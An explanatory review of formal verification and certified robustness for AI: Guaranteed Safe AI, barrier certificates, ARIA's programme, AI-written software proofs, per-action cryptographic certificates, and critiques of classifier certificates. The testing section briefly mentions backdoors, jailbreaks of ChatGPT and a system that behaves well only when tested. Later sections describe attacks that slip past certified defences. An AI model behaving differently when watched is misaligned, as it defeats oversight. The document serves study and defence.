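Guaranteed Safe AI, the approach proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof certificate that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not, assuming that the world model is right. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where it simplifies, should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. The specification should reflect the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after public deliberation.

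The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help to produce pathogens or toxic chemicals, and to accept useful ones. The system has to verify that each sequence's risk of harm is below a conservative limit.

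They grade the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked, not by how likely it is to work.

| Part | Weaker grades | Middle grades | Stronger grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics soundly; 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
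| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges; 2: plain-language rules that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties; 4: logical rules in which neural networks represent some human concepts; 5: rules that AI assembles from parts that people have audited | 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
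| Verifier (0–10) | 0: none; 1–5: increasingly thorough tests | 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever; 8: the same, with known coverage after a limited time | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require a verifier of grade 8 or higher. Some existing tools meet that standard. For example, α,β-CROWN works at grade 9 when it proves that a label cannot change within a norm ball, but the specification concerns only the label.

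Specifications are much harder to write for general-purpose systems. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful replaces this problem with that of reading beliefs out of a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm might work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower targets, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in a permitted location.

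### Why testing would not be enough

Dalrymple and colleagues value testing because it finds faults that developers can fix, but they do not think it can justify high confidence in a powerful system. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that testers would have almost no chance of finding.

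Test results also carry over only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test. Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. Other drivers may later get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and the result would then no longer apply. Widespread use of powerful AI is likely to create new situations of this kind. A system that could recognise a test might even behave well only during tests.

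Even if nothing changes, the million miles show only that the failure rate is below three per million miles, at 95% confidence. That is a weaker bound than the one Dalrymple and colleagues give, who conclude that the rate is "probably" below one per million miles.

Advocates of certifying the whole system compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, fewer than 0.4% failed per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers use approximate models and generous safety margins, and they inspect bridges after construction.

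### Barrier certificates

Control engineers already have a way to prove that a moving system stays safe. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

- B is negative at every possible starting state
- B is positive at every unsafe state
- B never increases as the system moves

If B starts out negative and never increases, it can never become positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

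Consider a drone that should hover at a fixed height. Let x be its distance in metres above that height (negative if it is below). It starts within one metre of the right height, and two metres or more is unsafe because it would hit the ceiling or the floor. Suppose the controller always moves it back at a speed proportional to the error:

dx/dt = −x

Take B = x² − 2. At the start |x| is at most 1, so B is at most −1. In the unsafe region |x| is at least 2, so B is at least 2. The rate of change of B is

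dB/dt = 2x · dx/dt = −2x²

which is never positive. All three conditions hold, so the drone stays safe forever from any of the infinitely many starting heights. This equation is easy to solve, but the proof did not use the solution, so the same method can work for systems whose equations nobody can solve.

The method also works for a learned controller. Suppose the drone is unstable and moves according to dx/dt = x + u, where u is the controller's correction. With no correction, an error of ten centimetres grows to two metres in three seconds. The ideal correction, u = −2x, gives the equation above, dx/dt = −x. A neural network that has learned this rule will be off by a small amount e, so dx/dt = −x + e.

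B may now increase slightly when x is close to zero, which breaks the third condition. However, B only has to decrease wherever it equals zero, because a path must cross that boundary before B can become positive. The boundary is at |x| = √2, or about 1.41 metres, where

dB/dt = 2x · (−x + e) ≤ −4 + 2.83 · |e|

This is negative whenever |e| is below 1.41, so the network can make quite large errors without endangering the drone. If a verifier proves that the network's correction is always within 1 of the ideal one, then dB/dt is at most −1.17 at the boundary and the drone cannot escape.

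In this example the boundary has two points, so running the network twice is enough to check it. A real drone's state also includes its velocity and tilt, so the boundary is a surface with infinitely many points. Checking all of them requires network verification tools, which tend to work well on controllers because controller networks have few inputs.

Finding B is often the hardest step, and for a complex system it may be impossible to write by hand. Engineers can instead train a second neural network to serve as B. Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier then checks the whole region for violations. If it finds one, engineers add that state to the training data and repeat the cycle. The certificate is valid only once the verifier has proved that no violations remain. Anyone who receives it can check the conditions again without repeating the search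 for B.

A related certificate handles random disturbances such as turbulence. It uses a quantity V, called a supermartingale, that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average. If V starts at 0.01, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, built a funding programme called Safeguarded AI around these ideas. The programme's first thesis, which set out its aims, appeared in early 2024. ARIA wanted to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a framework that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

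In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, published a second thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which gave two reasons for the change. First, AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled the programme's machine learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for fine-tuning models into tools for modelling and proof. Presumably ARIA saw less need to train specialised models when general ones were improving so quickly. Second, timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient.

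The programme is due to end in late 2027. It now aims to build open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs while people review the results. Its first application is cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as evidence that verification works there. Verified components, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a piloted helicopter. But people had to write those proofs by hand, and the effort grew steeply with the size of the system.

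Much of the programme has thus moved from certifying AI to using AI to certify other things. Neither of Ammann's reasons is evidence that gatekeepers would fail technically, and the second thesis keeps part of the idea, in control systems for power grids or medical devices whose main controller, monitor and backup controller are certified together. However, the programme no longer relies on governments agreeing to require such checks, and without a requirement, developers of the most powerful models can go without them.

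### Proofs that AI writes

Proofs about even simple software used to take experts years, which was a strong practical argument against the approach. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, provided strong evidence that it can. Working with Theorem, a software verification company, Anthropic used its language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The team included Nicholas Carlini, who had helped break the image-classifier defences in 2018.

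The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It can't try every input. Trying even the roughly 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs would take 38 million years at a billion a second.

Claude converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian. It then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library. The proofs cover all inputs under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

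The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point, far more than anyone could review. A separate proof checker called Rocq verified that they matched the specifications, so nobody has to review them or trust Claude's reasoning. People still need to trust Rocq, the specifications and the description of the computer.

The work also uncovered bugs that years of testing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

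Anthropic stresses that verified software can still contain errors. The guarantees cover only single-threaded, self-contained programs compiled for the RISC-V processor design and running in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Most phones and servers use other processors, so they run different compiled code. The specification also requires only that a program never crash, so a decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would meet it.

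Google DeepMind has since used AI to prove a more demanding property, that the compiled encryption code of Signal, a messaging app, does what its specification requires (Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). The code was compiled for Arm processors, which most phones use. AI agents wrote 1.2 million lines to specify the encryption and check the reasoning behind it, and another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program matches the specification. They flagged 1% of the code for people to review. The proof covers only the encryption library, so an attacker could still steal messages through another part of the app or the phone. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in concluding that Signal is safe.

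These results show that AI can now do much of the verifier's work, but they give less support to the other two parts of the framework. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that someone must first write down how a program should behave, and that even verified programs may do unexpected things that let attackers in. The world models were also unusually easy to build, because people designed the processors and documented every instruction, while no comparable documentation exists for traffic, the human body or an economy.

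### A certificate for a single action

An AI agent, a system that takes actions such as paying bills or installing software, can do too many things for anyone to verify them all in advance. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching a certificate to each important action. Before paying an invoice, for example, an agent would have to supply a cryptographic proof that the payment complies with the company's policy, whereas an ordinary digital signature shows only who sent the request.

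The method translates the policy into an arithmetic expression that equals zero when an action complies and is positive when it does not. The basic rules are simple:

- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)²
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q

None of these expressions can be negative. A sum is therefore zero only if both parts are zero, and a product is zero if at least one part is.

Suppose an invoice amount a must equal the amount o on the purchase order, and the supplier's number s must be 17 or 23. The policy becomes

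(a − o)² + (s − 17)² · (s − 23)²

An invoice for 500 from supplier 23, on an order for 500, gives 0 + 36 × 0 = 0, so it complies. An invoice for 510 from the same supplier gives 100, and one for the right amount from supplier 20 gives 9 × 9 = 81, so neither complies. Gabbay shows that the same approach also works for computations with many steps, provided the agent supplies a record of how each step follows from earlier ones.

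The agent, or a separate program, then produces a short cryptographic proof that the expression equals zero. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if it fails. The system does not need to trust the agent or repeat its calculations. The proof can also keep some data secret, such as the contents of the purchase order.

This is a proposal, and Gabbay says that how much computation such proofs require still has to be measured. He also stresses that a certificate cannot show that the policy is wise or that the software translating it has no bugs. A certificate also has no world model, so a payment that matches a false purchase order will receive a valid certificate.

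FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, proves that a particular language model produced a particular reply (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). The proof would reveal whether a provider had secretly substituted a cheaper model, but a harmful reply could be proved in the same way. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as running the model normally. Proving that an action complies with a short policy should take far less, because the proof does not have to cover the billions of calculations inside the model.

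### When the world differs from the model

The main objection to certifying whole systems is that a proof about a model of the world applies to the real system only if the model is accurate. The drone's certificate assumed still air. If a steady draught pushes the drone upward at three metres per second, its motion becomes dx/dt = −x + 3, and a drone that starts one metre too high reaches the ceiling in 0.69 seconds. The certificate's mathematics is still correct, but only for a room without a draught.

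This can happen even with software, where good models exist. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) discusses a program that its developers had proved correct with Lean, another proof checker. In 105 million runs, tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

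The gap is likely to be much wider for systems that deal with people. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples include a medical adviser, which would need a model of the human body, and a system for stabilising the climate. Engineers would have to learn much of such models from data and check them by comparing their predictions with observations. The approach would then depend on the kind of evidence that its proponents consider too weak when developers use it to show directly that an AI system is safe.

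Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety over n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, the probability of staying safe for a full day is at least about 92%. Establishing so small an ε is difficult because it would take about three million independent observations without an error.

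Another option is to allow for every possibility within a range, without assigning probabilities. In the drone example, a draught of speed w has the same effect as an error e in the controller, so the earlier calculation also proves safety for any pattern of draughts below 1.41 metres per second if the controller is exact. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, because an accurate model of a person may be too complex to understand. However, this approach can require a system to be very cautious. For example, a car that must allow for any pedestrian to run into the road at any moment may have to drive very slowly.

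They also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But people may not be able to extract and audit a world model inside a neural network. Serious accidents can also happen without a plan. For example, a badly designed controller could black out a power grid without modelling anything beyond the grid.

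The most general reply from supporters of whole-system certification is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because regulators can then challenge the assumptions and machines can monitor them. A drone with a wind sensor could switch to a backup controller as soon as the wind exceeded the certified limit. The backup has to cope with conditions outside the original model, so it needs its own certificate based on weaker assumptions. In a self-driving car, the backup must also be able to make a safe stop, because just switching off the main controller in traffic would be dangerous.

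## The case that a certificate does not make a model secure

Proponents of whole-system certification think that certificates for a classifier's labels cover too little. Other critics accept the narrower goal of protecting a classifier from adversarial examples but doubt that certificates achieve it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues give the fullest statement of this view in their 2025 position paper. They do not dispute the theorems, but argue that a certificate covers less than its name suggests and so may provide "security theater", an appearance of protection. Some of their objections are mathematical, particularly those about which changes a proof covers. Others are about how researchers describe certificates to users, and better descriptions could answer those.

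### A stable answer can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. Researchers often describe it as a distance within which no adversarial example exists, but the two descriptions agree only if the model labelled the original picture correctly. They can check this in an experiment, because test pictures come with their true labels. A deployed model receives pictures without labels. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake for every picture within the radius, and the nearest picture that it labels differently may be one it labels correctly.

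One example is a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose that for any picture, it labels 75% of the noisy copies "cat" and the rest "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.67, so with σ = 0.5 the smoothing formula gives a certified radius of 0.25 × (0.67 + 0.67), or about 0.34. Every picture gets this certificate, including photographs of trucks. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test pictures, the classifier is right 10% of the time. Its certified robust accuracy (CRA) is also 10%, because CRA counts only correct answers. Anyone who looks up the CRA can see how poor the model is, but a user can't tell this from one picture and its radius.

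Supporters of certification concede the point. Brau and colleagues write that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the ball. Certifying correctness would require access to the true answer when the model is used, and in their view no current approach comes close to certifying that. The objection therefore concerns how researchers describe certificates. They can meet it without changing any proofs, but they have to stop calling the radius a distance to the nearest error.

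### When someone has already altered the picture

An adversarial example can have a certificate too. Suppose a photograph has a certified radius r, and an altered version with a different label has a certified radius s. Every image within r of the photograph gets the first label, and every image within s of the altered version gets the second, so the two must be at least r + s apart. If both radii are 0.24, the attacker must have changed the photograph by at least 0.48. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is just over two brightness steps per value, which nobody would notice. An actual attack may need a larger change, but the certificates alone don't guarantee that the change will be visible.

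Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend certificates against this objection. Suppose an attacker can change a picture by at most ε, measured in an ℓp norm such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞, and the operator accepts an answer only if the picture received has a certified radius of at least ε. The original picture then lies inside the certified ball, so the model gives both versions the same label and the attack has failed. Mangal and colleagues state as a theorem that no input passing this check is an adversarial example.

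Cullen, Montague and colleagues also prove that a certificate carries no information about whether anyone has attacked the input. They accept that the label can't change under the first theorem's limit on the attacker, but add that it may still be wrong. Their theorem assumes no such limit, so the two results are compatible. In the example, the attacker moved the picture by 0.48 when the certificates covered changes of up to 0.24, so the first theorem did not apply. The operator can't detect this, because measuring the change would require the original picture.

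Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein showed in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) that attackers can move an image outside the ball its certificate covers and still produce a plausible picture. Their changes were large in total but smooth, so the altered pictures look natural in the paper's examples. A smoothed classifier labelled one altered picture of a black swan as a hook and gave it a large certified radius. The table compares the mean certified radii of ordinary and altered pictures.

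| Pictures | Noise level σ | Mean radius, unaltered pictures | Mean radius, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered pictures had larger radii at every noise level. On ImageNet, they had larger radii only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe the result as general. To save computing time, the researchers tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each ImageNet picture, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

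Methods other than smoothing are affected too. Ghiasi and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks trained with interval and linear bounds, at an ℓ∞ limit of eight brightness steps. About 33% of the altered pictures received a wrong label with a certificate, while only 28% to 29% of the unaltered pictures received the right label with one.

Ghiasi and colleagues point out that all these certificates are technically correct. The classifier does label both the altered swan and the pictures around it as hooks. But a large radius is poor evidence that a label is right when someone may have chosen the picture to get that radius.

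### What a missing certificate is worth

Cullen, Montague and colleagues consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information an operator can currently act on. Mangal and colleagues likewise suggest that a system could reject uncertified inputs or pass them to a person.

There is some evidence for treating a small radius as a warning. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) found that correctly classified inputs have a much larger radius on average than misclassified ones, whether or not an attacker caused the mistake. It proposes rejecting inputs with small radii, which would catch some ordinary errors as well as attacks. But its experiments used three standard attacks, which are designed only to change the label. Ghiasi and colleagues designed their attack to produce large radii as well. On CIFAR-10, a rule that accepted inputs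 with large radii would have favoured their images over ordinary ones, so a large radius is not a reason to trust an input.

Calling the warning "reliable" also overstates it, because an incomplete certifier fails to certify some robust inputs. If a model has a clean accuracy of 80% and a CRA of 55%, an operator who rejects every uncertified picture loses correct answers on 25 of every 100 pictures. Mangal and colleagues add that an attacker can deliberately make the check fail, which makes the system less useful without producing a wrong answer. If a person reviews each rejected picture, the attacker could also overload the reviewer.

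### When the attacker uses another norm

Every certified radius is measured in a particular norm, but an attacker is not limited to that norm. The conversion from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ that limits smoothing applies to every ℓ2 certificate. On a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, even an ℓ2 radius of 1, which is large by current standards, guarantees that the label stays the same only if each colour value changes by no more than about 0.0026, or two thirds of a brightness step. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the same radius allows about 4.6 steps, still below the usual test limit of eight.

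A certificate can also exclude changes that are smaller, by another measure, than ones it covers. If it covers changes of up to eight steps in every value, it doesn't cover a change of nine steps to even a single value, although that change is far smaller in Euclidean distance than many of the changes it does cover.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues prove the general rule for converting a radius from one norm to another. The rule identifies where adversarial examples could exist, but there may not be any there.

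This objection concerns the mathematics, since rewording a certificate doesn't enlarge the ball it covers. The obvious remedy is to prove robustness in the norm that the attacker is likely to use. Verifiers based on interval or linear bounds can work with ℓ∞ directly, but randomized smoothing is close to its limit for ℓ∞ on large images. Cullen, Montague and colleagues also want researchers to combine several certificates and to judge methods by how many kinds of change they cover. That would shrink the gaps in coverage, but an attacker could still exploit any gap that remained.

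### Rotations, lighting and stickers

Some changes keep a picture's meaning but move it far outside any small norm ball. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of its range changes it by 5.5 in Euclidean distance. That is 23 times the certified radius of 0.24 in the opening example, but a person sees only a brighter picture. Rotating a picture slightly also changes it by a large distance, because every edge moves. Mangal and colleagues list physical attacks that are not confined to a norm ball, such as patterned glasses that fool face recognition and stickers that make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

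Ideally, a certificate would cover every change to a picture that preserves its meaning. Mangal and colleagues think this set of changes is impossible to specify formally. A second neural network could check whether two pictures mean the same thing, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. The researchers defend the norm ball as a minimum requirement and a starting point for other kinds of certificates.

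The extension works for rotation because a single number, the angle, describes the change, even though all the pixel values may differ. Researchers can therefore apply norm-ball methods to the angle instead of the pixels. *TSS* (2020) gives certificates for ImageNet pictures that cover rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with brightness changes of up to 20% and an additional arbitrary change of 0.05 in Euclidean distance. So the objection that certificates can't handle rotation is out of date, but someone still has to list in advance the kinds of change that matter.

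Certificates against sticker attacks use a different threat model, in which the attacker may change only what is inside one small square, called a patch. One family of defences covers parts of the picture with masks, chosen so that wherever a patch of the permitted size is placed, at least one mask hides it completely. With that mask in place, the clean and patched pictures are identical, so the network must give them the same label. If a clean picture keeps its label under every pair of masks, the defence can recover that label from any patched version.

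Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that this method certifies clean pictures, but a deployed system may receive one that already carries a patch. Suppose a sticker has changed the network's answer from "stop sign" to "speed limit". The mask that hides the sticker brings back "stop sign", and the certificate fails because it requires the masked and unmasked answers to agree. Zhou and colleagues prove that the certificate always fails when a patch has changed the label of a picture that had a certificate when clean. The defence may still recover the right label, but the operator gets no certificate for it.

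The masking method MRCert uses separate rules for clean and patched pictures and combines up to four masks. On ImageNet, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on patched pictures, for patches 16 pixels wide, while PatchCURE, an earlier masking method, failed completely. A patch of that size covers about 0.5% of a 224 by 224 picture. The guarantee assumes that the attacker adds a single patch within the size limit and that the network would have labelled the clean picture correctly. If the network would have mislabelled the clean picture, MRCert can certify the wrong label. Changing the threat model thus widens the range of attacks that a certificate covers, but the certificate still shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

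### Do certificates help attackers?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues also argue that certificates can weaken security, because they show an attacker where no adversarial example can be. Their evidence comes from an earlier study by a group that included several of them. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared an attack that uses certificates with standard attacks.

The attack that used certificates made smaller changes to the pictures than standard attacks did. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, its median successful change was 0.83 in Euclidean distance, compared with 0.92 for the best standard attack. If each change were spread evenly over the picture, that would be a drop from 4.2 brightness steps per value to 3.8. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where the medians were 1.14 and 2.05. However, each median covers only the pictures on which that attack succeeded,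 which was 63% of the ImageNet pictures for the new attack and 82% for the standard one, so part of the difference may come from easier pictures. On CIFAR-10 the success rates were almost equal. Knowing the certificates therefore made attacks harder to notice but no more likely to succeed. None of the attacks broke a certificate, since every successful change lay outside the certified radius.

The study provides less support for the claim that publishing certificates is dangerous. It assumed an attacker who could compute gradients of the smoothed model and knew the noise level, at least approximately. Someone with that much access can work out the certificates without the operator's help. Publication matters mainly for attackers who see only the model's answers, and withholding only the radius would do little to stop them. Anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can rebuild a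 smoothing certificate, and anyone who knows the top two scores of a 1-Lipschitz network can compute its certificate by dividing the gap between them by 1.41. *Et Tu Certifications* therefore recommends releasing only the label. An attacker could still train a substitute model, though with more effort, and the study left testing this precaution to later work.

An attacker who knows the certified radius still can't change the label by altering the picture less than that radius. Defenders can also use such attacks to find out how much a certificate understates a model's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the changes found by the new attack were typically 56% larger than the certified radius. For a typical picture, the smallest change that alters the label is therefore between one and about one and a half times the radius.

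### Does the norm ball overstate the threat?

Mangal and colleagues note that critics call the norm-ball threat model too weak, because real attackers can leave the ball, and also too strong, because it lets the attacker set every value of the input exactly.

That control is more realistic in some applications than in others. In the slides *Certification of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Brau reports that for the median ImageNet picture, a change about 1,200 times weaker than the picture itself can fool an ordinary network. Someone uploading a file to a content filter can make such a change precisely, but someone putting a sticker on a road sign can't, because distance, viewing angle, light and camera noise all affect the pixel values. Brau concludes that small norm balls may exaggerate the threat and lead people to underestimate real-world robustness. A low CRA would then be a poor reason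 to reject a camera system that only physical attacks can reach.

A bounded guarantee still protects against a whole class of attacks. Mangal and colleagues show that if pictures of different true classes are at least 2ε apart, and no change of up to ε alters a picture's true class, then no attack within ε can push a model's accuracy below its certified robust accuracy (CRA). The measured CRA is subject to sampling error because the test set is finite. A model with a CRA of 55% will therefore answer at least about 55 in 100 pictures correctly under the worst possible attack of that size, provided the pictures come from the same source as the test set. This guarantee covers correctness because the researchers checked the labels of the test pictures. But it applies to the model's average performance, so it can't show which of the 100 answers are right.

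### What users hear

Cullen, Montague and colleagues make the charge of security theater because operators of a "certified" model may neglect other protections. A robustness certificate does not stop anyone from stealing the model, for example. The certifier's own code can also contain exploitable flaws, as *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found in one published program. Cullen and colleagues compare certificates with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Critics of differential privacy have warned that companies could advertise the guarantee while giving users little protection.

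An accurate description would remove much of this danger. Users are unlikely to read "This answer would stay the same after any change of up to 0.24 in Euclidean distance" as a promise that the answer is right. But most users could not judge whether 0.24 is a lot. Cullen, Montague and colleagues give the example of a radius of 2, which might contain all the other pictures in a data set or none of them. An operator could make the number easier to interpret by also reporting the typical distance between pictures of different classes, or the smallest change that people notice.

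They acknowledge the counterargument that any certified protection is better than none. That depends on what the operator would have done otherwise. Adding a certificate to existing defences makes some attacks impossible, but replacing human review with one might leave the system worse off. Their claim that users will misread certificates is so far only a prediction, and they call for research on how the way certificates are presented affects what users expect. There have been few real users to study. Mangal and colleagues observed in 2023 that certified defences were not widely used, and in 2025 Cullen, Montague and colleagues still described the technology as far from ready for deployment.

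## How much accuracy certification costs, and whether scale recovers it

A certified model is useful only if it is accurate enough to deploy. The best ordinary classifiers label close to 100% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. A Lipschitz-bounded network from 2021 labeled 74.6% correctly, and its certified robust accuracy (CRA) at a radius of 36/255 was 61.4%. Newer certified networks have closed much of the gap with ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10, but much less of it on ImageNet.

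The table shows four designs. Cayley (2021) has layers built with the Cayley transform. LiResNet (2023) estimates the Lipschitz constants of its layers during training and penalises large ones. The BRONet figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and the LipNeXt figures come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). Some networks were also trained on images generated in the style of the data set.

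| Data set and radius | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Cayley (2021, historical) | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
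| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LiResNet (2023, historical) | 51 million | No | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 86 million | No | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet (2025) | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet (2023, historical) | 51 million | No | 18.8% | 14.2% |
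| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues give no figure for BRONet at radius 1. They trained a separate LipNeXt for each of the two ImageNet radii, so no single network has both 57.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% CRA at radius 1. The network trained for the larger radius has 16 points lower clean accuracy than the other.

The smaller radius gives little protection. A change of 36/255 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture shifts each value by about two thirds of a brightness step. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, it shifts each value by less than a tenth of a step.

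Hu and colleagues chose to report ImageNet results at radius 1 because researchers who work on randomized smoothing usually do. However, their table compares LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks, so it doesn't show which approach certifies more pictures. Clean accuracy suggests that Lipschitz networks still trail smoothed ones. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 correctly labelled 67% of unaltered ImageNet pictures with light noise and 44% with heavy noise. Seven years later, LipNeXt is lower in both cases, with 57.0% at the small radius and 41.0% at radius 1. Hu and colleagues object to smoothing because its certificates are only probabilistic and are slow to compute. They note that the computing time has limited most studies to at most 1,000 test pictures.

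### Where the gains up to 2025 came from

BRONet's layers use a formula that produces an exactly orthogonal matrix from any tall matrix V with independent columns:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This matrix reverses every direction that the columns of V span and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W takes (3, 4) to (−4, −3), which has the same length. A square V would reverse everything and give W = −I regardless of its entries, so V must have fewer columns than rows. Unlike SOC's exponential layers, the formula needs no truncated series.

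BRONet also has a new loss, which multiplies the usual cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network gives the true class after subtracting an offset from that class's score. If β is 2, the loss is multiplied by 0.01 for a picture with p = 0.9 and by 0.25 for one with p = 0.5. Training therefore concentrates on pictures that don't yet have a comfortable margin.

Lai and colleagues added their changes to LiResNet one at a time on ImageNet, starting from a larger version than the one in the table. The new loss accounted for more than half of the total improvement, raising CRA at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. A different pooling step then raised it to 37.1%, and the orthogonal layers raised it to 37.6%.

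Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of layer matters little. They put seven types of Lipschitz layer into the same architecture and trained each version on CIFAR-10 with the same loss and four million generated images. CRA ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The version with Cayley layers reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% for the original Cayley network in 2021. Most of that 16-point increase must come from the newer architecture, loss and data, since both networks make their layers orthogonal in the same way.

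### How LipNeXt works

Hu and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have stayed small because keeping their matrices orthogonal takes too much computation. LipNeXt reduces this computation by using a faster optimizer and avoiding convolutions.

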